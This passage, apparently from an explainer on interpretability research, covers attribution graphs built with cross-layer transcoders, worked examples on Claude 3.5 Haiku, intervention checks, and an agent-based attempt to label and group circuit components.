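The audit is rather rough. It criticises Wang and colleagues for not stating that their circuit covers every route, but they had tested this and reported that it failed. It also gives their circuit 10 heads instead of 26. A follow-up on 30 papers relied on abstracts and basic details, which can't show whether a paper discusses its assumptions later in the text. The list of assumptions is more useful than the counts because each assumption suggests an experiment.

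### Attribution graphs

An attention head can do many unrelated jobs, so a circuit made of heads may describe only what they do in one kind of sentence. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a method from Anthropic that builds circuits from features instead and traces one prompt at a time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

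The features come from a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It learns to predict what the model's multi-layer perceptrons will output, using a small number of active features. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to all the later ones. The version for Haiku has 30 million features. (Its sparsity penalty uses the tanh function, which Anthropic had given up on for SAEs a year earlier.)

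To build an *attribution graph* for a prompt, a program does the following:

1. It runs the prompt and replaces the perceptrons with the transcoder's active features.
2. It adds error terms to make up for whatever the features get wrong, and copies the attention patterns from the original model. The result gives exactly the same output as the model on this prompt.
3. It calculates the strength of each connection by multiplying the activation of the earlier feature by the weight between the two.
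4. It removes the features and connections that contribute least to the output. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes tenfold and loses about 20% of the explanation.

Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and connects with a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". A "capital" feature has an activation of 3 and connects to the same feature with a weight of 0.4. Multiplying each activation by its weight gives connection strengths of 2 and 1.2, which add up to 3.2. If the "Austin" feature needs a total of at least 1.5 to fire, we can predict from the graph that removing "Texas" will silence it and removing "capital" will only weaken it.

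Copying the attention patterns makes this arithmetic possible, but the graph then can't show why a head attends to one word and not another. In the indirect-object circuit, for example, the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name-mover heads attend, so an attribution graph would probably miss the central step.

### Reading a graph

Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. People label each feature by examining the texts that activate it and the words it promotes. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but found human ones more reliable. They also merged features that play the same role in the prompt. When the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features responded to "digital" in different contexts. Only the initial D mattered for this prompt, so the researchers treated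 the three as one. They tried several ways of grouping features automatically, but none covered all the groupings they needed.

According to Anthropic's post on the work, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, understanding one graph takes a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. They said the fraction was difficult to quantify, and it is their own impression, much like Olah's estimate that his team understood 3,000 neurons "quite well".

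One example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". It also shows a path from Dallas to "Austin" that bypasses Texas.

Close reading sometimes contradicted what the researchers expected. They had assumed that when Haiku writes rhyming poems, it chooses a rhyme only when it reaches the end of a line. But in a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Changing the features at that point changed the final word, while changing them at other positions had no effect. The researchers found planned words like these in about half of the poems they examined.

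### Checking a graph by intervention

A graph describes the replacement model, which may work differently from the original. Lindsey and colleagues therefore tested their explanations on Haiku itself. They fixed the feature labels and groups before seeing the results. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

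Some of the tests are not independent evidence, because holding the model's activity fixed up to a chosen layer forces some effects before that layer to agree with the graph. The researchers put most weight on changes in the model's answer, which this procedure does not force to agree.

For the addition problem 36 + 59, the graph has one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the total. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, from 6 and 6, but the model answered 91. Both interventions changed only the last digit, which supports the separation into two kinds of path, but the second result doesn't fit the idea that the model uses the remaining digit twice.

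Ameisen and colleagues also checked many connections at once. In a smaller model, they compared how strongly the graph linked two features with how much removing one changed the other. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is fairly good for an average connection, but the differences between the replacement model and the real one grew considerably over several layers. They deliberately did not measure how much of the model's behaviour their simplified diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features for recognising that a prompt is about arithmetic.

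### Automating the labels and groups

Building a graph no longer takes much labour. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a free library that generates graphs for openly available models, with a website for exploring them. Reading the graphs is harder to automate. The closest attempt so far, by Haklay and colleagues, works on circuits made of heads and perceptrons. They had a Claude agent describe each component of a published circuit, then had Claude group the components by function.

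Claude had memorised the indirect-object circuit. When the researchers asked about it, without any experiments, Claude listed the groups and many of the heads by layer and number. To test whether Claude was also using the evidence, they mixed growing amounts of scrambled data into the results. The labels got much worse once more than 70% of the data was scrambled, so Claude was not relying on memory alone. With less scrambling, the labels stayed about as good, which could mean that Claude remembered the answers or that it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

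Haklay and colleagues therefore tried a test that doesn't require a known correct answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's predictions almost unchanged. They measured the effect of every exchange, then scored each grouping from −1 to 1 by how much more interchangeable heads were within groups than between them.

| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups, average | Agent's groups, best run |
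|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Coloured objects, GPT-2 medium | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Tracking objects in boxes, LLaMA-7B | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent came close to the experts on two of these circuits and fell well short on the other two. It did worst on the largest circuit, which has 64 heads and is in LLaMA-7B. That is discouraging for attribution graphs, which often have hundreds of nodes. But the experts' groups for coloured objects scored only 0.02, so either those groups are doubtful or heads can share a function without being interchangeable.
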